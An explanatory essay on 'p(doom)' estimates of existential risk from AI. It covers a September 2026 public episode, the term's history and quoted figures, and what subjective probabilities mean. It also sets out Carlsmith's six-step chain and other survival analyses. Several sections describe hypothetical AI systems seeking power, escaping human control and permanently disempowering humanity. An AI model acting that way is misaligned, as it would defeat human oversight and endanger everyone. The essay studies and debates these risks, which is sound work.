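# The usefulness of probability estimates for existential risk from advanced AI

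## What is a probability of AI catastrophe, and why do people quote one?

A probability of AI catastrophe is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, which includes a permanent loss of control to AI. People in the field call this estimate p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Philosophers call roughly the same outcome an existential catastrophe, but the exact event, period and conditions vary from speaker to speaker. Most people who give high figures are thinking of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, rather than the systems now on sale. For more than a decade, these figures circulated mainly among AI researchers and readers of a few internet forums, until they reached the general public in September 2026.

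### The episode of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", but he gave no probability anywhere in the thread, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduced at length. He also accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, and called for agreements between American laboratories on the pace of development and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable.

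Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. He replied that Coxon was right, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. In a follow-up, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that concern generally rises with seniority, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

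A day later, Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had left two months before his company shares would have vested. Fortune (2026) put the count above 150 million by 10 September. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. Some took Hubinger's post for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reported that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC she was shocked, and that Anthropic declined to comment.

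Politicians reacted within days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat calling for urgent action, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called a briefing for fellow senators. Three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate backed the same bill, according to *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay of about 3,800 words asking the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed it, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* (International Business Times). *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* (The Indian Express) lists Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump among those who dismissed the concerns.

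On October 5, the New York City Council questioned Coxon and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its speaker, Julie Menin, asked the company panel to quantify the worst-case risk. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI did not know the figure and thought it made no difference whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, since none of these was remotely acceptable. Coxon had given no figure in September, but now came close to one by saying that, on the current path, he thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control to AI. The council was considering several bills at the time. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* describes proposals to pay whistleblowers a share of fines, let people harmed by AI sue developers in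 some circumstances, and require outside validation of some systems before their use in the city.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Tyler used the term again there in 2010, in an argument that anyone who wanted an estimate of "p(DOOM)" should not ask an organisation that was raising money to prevent it. The target was the body now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the forum's readers voted the comment down. No one has traced a continuous line from there. The term turns up again in late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published series of conversations with that same institute. Shah may have coined it afresh or picked it up from private talk. L’Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité* credits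 its later spread to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder. (The same article gives Hubinger's 10% to Coxon, a slip that shows how easily these figures come loose from the people who stated them.)

P(doom) came into wide use in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and in May the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began warning the public about AI. The same month, Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) reported Paul Christiano's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. By 2024 an Australian rock band had named its record label p(doom) Records.

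### Figures in circulation

Newspapers tend to repeat the same few numbers, often without a date. Hinton's are the best documented. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that in September 2026 the BBC asked him about a chance above 10% that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade, and he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". A month later he gave The Guardian a range of 10% to 20% over the next few decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* attributes the same range to him, over three decades.

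Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He has since stopped giving a single figure, and NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* quotes his reasons.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, is at the high end of the scale, and Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, is at the low end. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* compared their estimates in April 2024. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%, slightly lower than TechRadar's figure. It also reports that LeCun calls any guess a wild one but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Windows Central gives the plainest description of the event that Musk's estimate refers to.

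| Person | Figure | Date | Event and period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | October 2026 | AI causes human extinction within the next few decades | 凤凰网 |
| Dario Amodei | No single figure: "very low" on the right path, higher on the wrong one | September 2026 | AI development goes wrong; no period | NDTV |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | Undated | AI ends humanity; no period | Windows Central |
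| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Undated | "Doom", usually quoted with no event or period | Widely repeated |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.999999% | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity; no period | TechRadar |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | April 2024 | AI takes over or destroys humanity; no period | TechRadar |

### What kind of probability this is

The numbers in the table are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something given the evidence that person has. An insurer who puts the chance of a house fire at one in a thousand is instead using a frequency, found by counting houses and fires. Nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence this way, because nobody can count the civilisations that built one and see how many survived. Frequencies may inform a subjective probability, but two people can look at the same evidence and arrive at 2% and 40% without either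 making a mistake in arithmetic.

What, then, does a person who says "10%" commit themselves to? The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in the 1920s, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, answered in terms of bets. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens and nothing if it does not. A person's probability for the event is the price, as a share of the $100, at which they would as readily buy the ticket as sell it. Someone who believes in a 10% chance should regard $10 as the fair price, should be glad to buy at $8 and should refuse at $15. (The stakes have to be small, because most people dislike large gambles even at fair odds.)

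The betting picture also explains why a person's probabilities have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will cause a disaster killing at least a thousand people before 2030, and a 15% chance that it will cause such a disaster through a cyberattack. The second probability cannot sensibly be higher, because the first already includes disasters caused by cyberattacks. A trader can buy a ticket from the forecaster for $10 that pays $100 if AI causes any such disaster. The trader can then sell the forecaster a ticket for $15 that pays $100 only if AI causes one through a cyberattack. The forecaster now loses money whatever happens. If there is no disaster, neither ticket pays and the forecaster loses $5. If AI causes a disaster through a cyberattack, the two $100 payments cancel and the loss is still $5. If AI causes a disaster only in some other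 way, the forecaster owes $100 on the first ticket and loses $105 in total.

Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. De Finetti showed that a person whose betting prices break the rules of probability is always vulnerable to one, and later work proved that a person whose prices obey the rules never is. The rules are that no probability is below 0 or above 1, a certainty has probability 1, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. These rules govern only how one person's numbers relate to one another, so LeCun's figure and Yampolskiy's can both satisfy them.

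Nobody could collect on a bet after human extinction, so the optimist usually pays first. The optimist gives the pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum at an agreed date if humanity still exists. Ignoring interest, someone whose probability of extinction by that date is *p* would break even at a repayment of 100/(1 − *p*) dollars. That is about $111 at 10% and about $101 at 1%, so a pessimist and an optimist with those beliefs would both welcome a repayment of $105. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky made a bet of this form in 2017. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Someone who cared only about the money would break even on those terms at a probability of 50%.

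Many p(doom) figures are conditional probabilities, meaning that they give the probability of catastrophe if something else is true. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Safety Institute, gave 50% in October 2026, assuming that someone creates superintelligence. To compare this with Hubinger's figure, which has no such condition, a listener would also need Irving's probability that someone will create superintelligence within the decade.

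Amodei draws the same distinction when he refuses to give a single number. He told CNN that saying 10% makes the outcome sound like a roll of the dice, when he thinks it depends on which path companies and governments take. The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* has a longer transcript. As a hypothetical example, if the chance of catastrophe is 2% on a good path and 30% on a bad one, and the two paths are equally likely, the overall probability is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%. If the good path instead has a 90% chance, the overall probability is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 5%. The two overall probabilities differ by a factor of about three, although the probability of catastrophe on each path is the same in both cases.

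None of this shows whether a person's estimates are accurate. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) summarises a test that the psychologist Philip Tetlock developed for ordinary forecasts, in which each forecast is tied to something measurable and checked after a deadline. After enough forecasts, one can assess calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a well-calibrated person calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is only part of accuracy. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who said "30%" every morning would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Tetlock and his colleagues used the term "superforecasters" for the small group who did best, year after year, in a tournament of mostly geopolitical questions that American intelligence funded from 2011 to 2015. The term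 now covers anyone with a similar proven record.

### Why people state a figure

Researchers first quoted a probability of AI catastrophe as shorthand. A worried specialist may call the risk "high", a word that can mean 5% to one person and 90% to another. Asking for a number avoids this ambiguity, and it can also reveal that someone who seems cheerful expects the worst. Amodei said he once quoted such numbers because it was convenient.

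Hinton uses his number as a warning. Huang had complained in September that it rested on neither science nor research. Hinton replied in the Guardian interview, as relayed by 凤凰网, that he was not predicting anything and only wanted people to grasp that something extremely serious might happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats other people's estimates similarly. It does not vouch for the numbers and objects to people trading them at parties, but asks readers to treat them as reports of an emergency from across the field. It argues that even 5% would be ample reason to shut the field down.

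Some people want a number because they have a decision to make. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains that he set out to think about the probability after joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, because he did not know how worried to be. He gives the case for the institute as an expected value calculation, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. This calculation requires an estimate of how much the work would change the risk, but not of the size of the risk itself.

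Harford lists less serious motives for making forecasts of any kind. Predictions make better small talk than the weather, attract attention, and can build a reputation even when they turn out wrong. His example is Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century economic forecaster who tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy. The method did not work especially well, but Babson heavily advertised the forecasts that came true.

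## What does a quoted figure tell the listener?

"10%" is more precise than "high", but the listener still needs to know what it is the probability of. The outcome might be that everyone dies, or that people survive with no say in the future. The speaker may also have a date in mind, assume that someone builds superintelligence, or expect governments to step in. Speakers rarely state these details, and listeners tend to fill them in without noticing.

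### Which event, and by when

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several meanings of p(doom). Some people mean the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, others within 80 to 200 years. Others mean the chance that it kills us soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can), or soon after someone builds superintelligence. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance of AI ever killing us, and some people include nuclear war and climate change. A person who doubts that language models can ever become AGI will give a low figure for death within ten years, but might still give a very high one for death after superintelligence.

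In the discussion under King's post, Vladimir Nesov made up a conversation in which two people misunderstand each other. Alice is fairly sure that AI will leave humans alive but powerless, which she counts as doom, so she gives a p(doom) of 90%. Bob thinks that outcome is 95% likely, but he takes "doom" to mean that AI kills everyone, so he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge, when he is more certain than she is that they won't and is less bothered by it. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano preferred to talk directly about extinction, AI takeover or whatever concrete outcome the speaker has in mind.

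Someone who expects AI to kill all but a few thousand people can honestly put the chance of extinction near zero. Conversely, some definitions count a future in which everybody lives a very good life as doom, alongside everyone dying. Nathan Barnard's *Taboo P(doom)* describes such a future, in which humanity misses 99.99% of the value it could have created, for instance because it never spreads beyond Earth. Barnard worries that preventing a slow loss of power probably takes different work from preventing a massacre, so two people with the same p(doom) may have no project in common.

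The period a figure covers can change its meaning just as much. Hubinger's estimate was more than 10% within a decade. If the risk were exactly 10% in every decade that humanity reached, the chance of getting through a century would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, leaving a 65% chance of catastrophe. A person who means 10% over the whole century, spread evenly, expects a risk of only about 1% per decade. Hardly anyone expects the risk to be that steady, but readers who see the two figures side by side in a newspaper are comparing estimates that differ about tenfold in risk per decade.

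Listeners also need to know whether the speaker has adjusted the figure to account for other people's views. Hinton has said that his own reasoning points to a chance above 50%, but that he quotes 10% to 20% because many people he respects worry less. Either figure is reasonable to report, but averaging adjusted figures can mislead. Suppose one expert's own reasoning leads to 2% and another's leads to 40%, for an average of 21%. If the second expert hears about the 2% and cautiously comes down to 20%, the average falls to 11%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

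### Two people who both say 10%

Suppose Priya and Tom both mean human extinction by 2050, and both think that only superintelligence could cause it. Priya gives an 11% chance that anyone will build superintelligence by then, and a 90% chance of extinction if they do. Tom thinks superintelligence is 90% likely by then, and gives an 11% chance of extinction if it arrives. Each multiplies the two numbers and gets 9.9%.

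A ban on superintelligence that was certain to work would remove the same 9.9% risk for both Priya and Tom, but it would also remove the chance of a superintelligence that turns out well. Priya puts that chance at 11% × 10%, or about 1%, and Tom puts it at 90% × 89%, or about 80%. If such a machine would cure most diseases, Priya would lose almost nothing from the ban, while Tom would lose most of what he hopes for from the future. Tom would probably rather fund safety research. If it cut his estimate of the chance that a superintelligence turns out badly from 11% to 5%, his total risk would fall to 4.5% and he would keep most of the benefits.

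They would also react differently to news. If a laboratory convinced them both that it would finish a superintelligence next year, Tom's estimate would rise from 9.9% to 11%, while Priya's would rise to 90%.

An overall figure can also hide assumptions about what people will decide. A diplomat might put the risk at 30% without an international treaty on AI and 5% with one, and think a treaty is 80% likely. The diplomat's overall figure is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, and the diplomat believes that securing a treaty would cut the risk by 25 percentage points. A colleague who expects treaties to make no difference might also say 10%, but would see no reason to work on negotiations. If a minister hears "10%" from the diplomat, decides that the country can accept that risk and abandons the talks, the risk rises to 30% by the diplomat's own estimate.

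### Forecasting something that people control

The minister's mistake is one reason some critics call p(doom) fatalistic. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* complained that the figure leaves out what we do about the risk, so people hear it as a constant of nature, like the Planck constant. The word "doom" adds to this impression. A reader of *Taboo P(doom)* noticed that "the probability that we're doomed" can mean the chance that a disaster will happen or the chance that nobody can prevent it.

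The critics' deeper complaint is that forecasting suits people who only observe an outcome, while those who forecast AI risk can often influence it. Telling a spouse that the marriage has an 8% chance of ending in divorce within five years probably raises that chance. When the head of an AI company predicts that its rivals will never slow down, the rivals learn that this company isn't planning to slow down either. Optimists can do similar damage. Some give a low figure because they are sure that humanity will stop before doing anything reckless enough to threaten its survival, but their listeners take the figure to mean that there is no need to stop.

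Defenders of the number have a good reply. People forecast things that depend partly on themselves all the time, and an honest forecast already includes what they expect to do. Besides, very few people can move this total. One defender guessed that the gap between their own best and worst possible conduct was worth less than 0.01 percentage points. The diplomat's numbers bear this out. A citizen whose campaigning made the treaty one in a million more likely would lower the overall risk by 0.000025 percentage points, so "10%" is a perfectly good description of that citizen's situation. (The effort could still be worthwhile. If the catastrophe is extinction, a reduction that small saves about 2,000 lives on average.)

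By contrast, a president who could raise the chance of a treaty from 80% to 95% would lower the total risk from 10% to 6.25%. If the president alone could decide whether to sign, the risk would be 5% after signing and 30% after refusing, so 10% would not be the risk of either choice. The charge of fatalism is therefore strongest when the listener is powerful, and researchers most want to reach government officials and company executives with these figures.

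### Yudkowsky's objections and the question he would rather ask

Newspapers usually give Yudkowsky's own figure as over 95%, but he wishes people would stop asking. He wrote on X that he had spent two decades telling acquaintances not to trade guesses at parties about when AGI would arrive, and that just as they seemed to be listening, they took up p(doom) instead. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* has the whole thread, in which he makes five objections.

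Two of them match the examples above. He wants to know the chance of doom given a particular course of action, and he points out that people with the same number may have very different pictures of what will happen. He also thinks that forcing an intuition into a number may harm a person's thinking, and says he doesn't do this himself. The intuitions are, at best, rough log-odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold change in the odds is a step of the same size. A person who says 10% and could be wrong by one step either way is claiming a chance somewhere between 1% and 53%.

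His other two objections are about the people who give the numbers. He says most have never practised calibration or used a prediction market, so they can't know how reliable their "20%" is. He adds that in conversation the figure works like "some sort of weird astrological sign", which labels the speaker and makes it harder to think calmly about the facts.

Other researchers share some of this unease. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, refused to give an interviewer a figure. He said he wasn't especially confident in his answer and thought the custom of asking for off-the-cuff numbers made them seem more important than they are. One commenter compared p(doom) to the average of a list of numbers. Before two people share their averages, they know that they know nothing about each other's lists. If both then report an average of seven, they will assume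 that they agree, although their lists may have no numbers in common.

Another commenter defended numbers against Yudkowsky, arguing that they are clear and that people can check them against one another for consistency, which is impossible with hunches. This commenter would rather teach people how numbers mislead, and have them describe detailed scenarios as well, than give up the numbers. That seems a good answer to the objection to quantifying at all, but a weaker one to the complaint that people use numbers as badges, because people who use numbers that way have little interest in checking them.

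Instead of asking for someone's p(doom), Yudkowsky suggests asking, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" One reader answered that if AGI needs training runs many times larger than today's, the minimum is a permanent worldwide halt, which China and the United States would enforce by military treaty. If a run costing less than $50 million is enough, the reader wrote, perhaps no policy would work. A listener learns from this answer what the reader fears, which technical fact matters most, and what the reader would ask of a government, none of which they could learn from a p(doom) of 80%.

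Most of the other replies found fault with the question. They asked who was supposed to carry out the policy (the United Nations, American regulators, or the twenty most important people at each of the top laboratories) and why one policy had to be sufficient when several weak ones might be enough together. Someone answered that a package of policies is also a policy. A more serious complaint was that no policy prevents extinction with certainty, so the question depends on an unstated probability. A policy that leaves a 10% risk might count as sufficient for one person and not for another. To show how odd the wording is, one commenter imagined asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next fifty years.

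A defender thought this was pedantic, because someone who asks what it would take to fix a door doesn't want to hear the probability that a new hinge will fix it. Others tried to repair the question by setting a standard, such as a policy that would reduce the risk from AI to about that of nuclear war. With such a standard, the question is better than p(doom) for finding out what someone believes. It is also much harder to answer, because most people have some feeling about how likely disaster is but few have worked out the terms of a treaty.

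### What a rough figure is good for

Liron Shapira, who discusses his own figure in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, regularly asks guests on his online show Doom Debates for their p(doom). He says the question yields about one bit of information, the one that matters most, which is whether the guest accepts that the risk is somewhere between 10% and 90%. More than a third of his guests don't accept this, and either dispute the idea of such a probability or give an answer like 0.1%. He agrees that haggling over 30% or 70% is a waste of time.

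A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If exactly a third of guests fall outside the range, learning which group a guest belongs to gives, on average, −⅓ log₂ ⅓ − ⅔ log₂ ⅔, or about 0.92 bits, which almost exactly matches Shapira's estimate.

Shapira's favourite example is *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate on Doom Debates about whether to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, supported the ban and gave a figure of over 90%. Ball, who had helped draft the White House's AI Action Plan, opposed it and gave about 0.1%. In his closing remarks, Shapira said that their policies followed entirely from these numbers, and that if both men's estimates moved to around 25% or 40%, they would start to propose similar policies.

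The transcript suggests that some of the 900-fold gap between Tegmark's figure and Ball's comes from their having answered different questions. Tegmark gave the chance of losing control if governments went on regulating AI as little as they do now. He later reminded the audience of this condition and called himself "quite optimistic", because he didn't think China would allow a race to build something that nobody could control. Ball's figure included a human response that Tegmark had deliberately left out. He thinks forecasters go wrong by treating AI like a meteor that hits a society standing still. If a model looked capable of overthrowing the American government, he said, the company that built it would keep it back and call the authorities.

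Tegmark and Ball did disagree about how far anyone should rely on companies to hold back. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it either if they had known what it did. Ball also had a reason to oppose the ban that was unrelated to p(doom). He fears that a small group will control AI and rule over a large underclass, and he believes licensing would make this more likely. Raising his estimate to 25% would not remove that fear. Shapira is right that the audience could quickly tell from the two numbers which man was worried about losing control of AI, but the numbers explained less of the policy disagreement than he claimed.

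The AI safety advocate Mikhail Samin makes a more modest case in *In partial defence of p(doom)*. He asks people who work at leading AI companies for their figure to decide what to discuss with them. If the answer is below 1%, he talks about why AI might be dangerous at all. If it is 80%, he can skip that and discuss what someone in their position ought to do. He thinks the number is of little use between people who already know the arguments, and he doesn't think the term p(doom) is worth spreading. In his view, the main benefit of asking what someone believes is that he can then ask why they believe it.

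Samin takes an answer below 1% as a sign that the person probably hasn't met the arguments, or is in some way not very bright. Ball's example shows that this inference is risky, since he had spent an evening's debate answering those arguments. Samin's own estimate is about 80%, and most of the other 20% comes from the possibility that the American government will prevent everyone on Earth from building superintelligence until someone knows how to do it safely. Without that intervention, he considers disaster almost certain. A listener who heard only "80%" might not guess how much of his remaining optimism depends on one government.

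### How people hear numbers, and how they hear words

In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15% and called it optimistic. In a review, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog called himself a "rosy optimist" at 2.6%, though he still found that number dire. Both labels make sense among people who are used to hearing 50% or 90%. To anyone else, a 15% chance of catastrophe, which is more than one in seven, will sound high.

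The same group attaches special meaning to certain numbers. The essay *Varieties of doom* recalls an informal rule that anyone whose figure is over 10% is a "doomer", supposedly because a figure that high settles what that person should do about AI. Its writer used to say 12%, while warning that "doom" blended several different ideas, but never accepted that the number settled anything.

Millions of people came across these figures in September 2026 and took them as a safety alarm. Axios explained that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To the public, it sounded as if Boeing's head of safety had announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company didn't know how to fix it. If researchers do believe there is a 10% chance of extinction, the public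 understood them correctly. The public misunderstood a researcher only if that researcher said 10% to mean "I have no idea", which is a poor way to express it.

Other listeners dismiss the number. King found that many people on Twitter called it made up, and that explaining subjective probability to them only led to arguments about whether probability theory is valid. Most people already find explicit probabilities strange, as they do the idea that AI could kill everyone, so King thinks it unwise to introduce both at once. Campaigners against nuclear war and climate change persuaded the public without building their case around such numbers. King would tell a general audience that we are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology. One reader objected that opponents will say all technologies are risky and we are still here, an argument that can't be answered without returning to probabilities.

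People also interpret verbal estimates of probability differently, and the best evidence of this comes from intelligence agencies. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce it, meant a chance of about 65%, and was alarmed to learn that a senior State Department official had understood something much lower. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent later proposed fixed meanings for such expressions, including about 75% for "probable" and about 7% for "almost certainly not".

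In the 1970s Scott Barclay and colleagues tested phrases like these on 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. The officers read sentences that were identical except for the expression of probability, and said what percentage each one conveyed. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely on most of the rest. The CIA veteran Richards Heuer later described the experiment. In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of his book on intelligence analysis, he names "possible" and "probable" as common sources of ambiguity. He once argued for months with a colleague over whether an important source was "probably" genuine or "probably" under enemy control. When Heuer finally asked for a number, each man put the chance that he was right at no less than 51%. They realized that they were both very unsure, and the argument ended.

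*Def of Estimative Expressions*, a larger survey published by the CIA, collected answers from 240 analysts and 63 policy officers. Respondents agreed fairly well on the meaning of "likely" and "probable", but not on "possible", "might" or "we believe". The policy officers consistently took the expressions to mean lower probabilities than the analysts did. If this also happens with AI risk, a researcher who tells a minister that catastrophe is "possible", without giving a number, should expect the minister to understand a lower probability than the researcher meant.

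Agreeing on a list of phrases and the numbers they stand for helps somewhat. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found the range of numbers people most readily attach to each phrase. Their list for climate reports got its meaning across better than the official list of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. Speakers who give a range of numbers don't need a list. The post that reproduced Yudkowsky's thread recommends that people with no precise figure say "somewhere between X and Y". It also recommends giving one estimate for superintelligence built soon with present methods and another for everything taken together.

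The listener also may not know what event the speaker has in mind, a problem none of these studies addressed. Words can make the event clearer than a bare number can. In September 2026, shortly after joining OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence before they have better ways of aligning it, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". He added that most people could die in that case. Axios quoted this statement alongside the percentages from Hinton, Musk and Amodei, and it is more informative than any of them about the technology, the failure that would cause the disaster, and the difference between losing control and dying. But it gives no date, and readers have to guess how likely he meant by "expect" and "could".

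## How is a figure worked out from a chain of steps?

Priya and Tom each arrived at 9.9% by multiplying two probabilities. Researchers who want to show how they reached a figure often do the same with more steps. They list what would have to happen before a catastrophe, estimate how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. For example, the probability that A, B and C all happen is the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, times the probability of C given A and B. People accept this rule but argue about the numbers that go into it.

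### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He estimated the chance that AI systems will escape human control and permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The estimate concerns systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what they would gain from power over people.

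Carlsmith put the chance that such systems will be feasible and affordable by 2070 at 65%. If they are, he thought it 80% likely that there will be strong incentives to build them. (In the remaining 20%, collections of specialised programs mostly do the work instead.) His figure for alignment was 40%. This is the chance that systems which never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems which do seek it but still look attractive enough to deploy. He then gave 65% to deployed systems seeking power and doing more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He gave 40% to this growing until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and 95% to that loss being an existential catastrophe. The product is

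0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't involve every step, for instance if someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity despite little incentive to do so. He also warned readers not to rely much on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

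In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without publishing new numbers for the steps. A reader could get a rise of about that size just by becoming certain that such systems are feasible and that there are strong incentives to build them. With both of those steps set to 100%, Carlsmith's other four numbers give 9.9%. It is hard to tell whether the incentives step has already come true, because Carlsmith doesn't define how strong a "strong" incentive has to be.

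Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review the report, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects their reviews. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, whose combined figure for the whole chain was 1%. At the other extreme, Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave 77% using a shorter version with three steps, and also gave estimates for all six steps of the full version.

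| Step, if the earlier ones have happened | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Alignment is much harder than misalignment | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
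| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the steps up to alignment. Their estimates for feasibility, incentives and alignment multiply to 42%, and his to 21%. They were less worried about the later steps. They doubted that misaligned systems would do enormous damage, and they thought that even a trillion-dollar disaster would almost never end with humanity losing power. They also gave only 40% to the last step, which is largely a moral question about what would count as a loss. Writing out a chain is useful even if one distrusts the product, because it shows where forecasters disagree.

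### Listing the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, instead ask how humanity could survive, and find four main ways. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI is built, its goals could lead it to leave people alone, or people could reliably detect and disable any system with the goal of destroying them. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. They count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of people's ability to direct their own lives as destruction, but not a mere loss of political control. They also look ahead a few thousand years, so their results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

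A reader estimates the chance that each story succeeds if the previous ones have failed, then multiplies the chances of failure to get the probability of destruction. Giving each of the four stories a 50% chance of success yields 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 90% each, the result is 0.01%, and at 10% each, it is about 66%. A reader who has some faith in alignment but little in scientific barriers might give the four stories 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which yields 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%.

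Cappelen and colleagues think these calculations make it hard to justify a risk estimate below 5%. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a scientific barrier or a ban will save humanity by preventing extremely powerful AI. That leaves a 20% chance that such AI emerges, so to get the total risk under 5%, the reader has to be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight will then work. They want to shift the burden of proof because people who are relaxed about the risk are relying on stories of survival that, like stories of destruction, sound speculative, and they usually haven't spelled those stories out.

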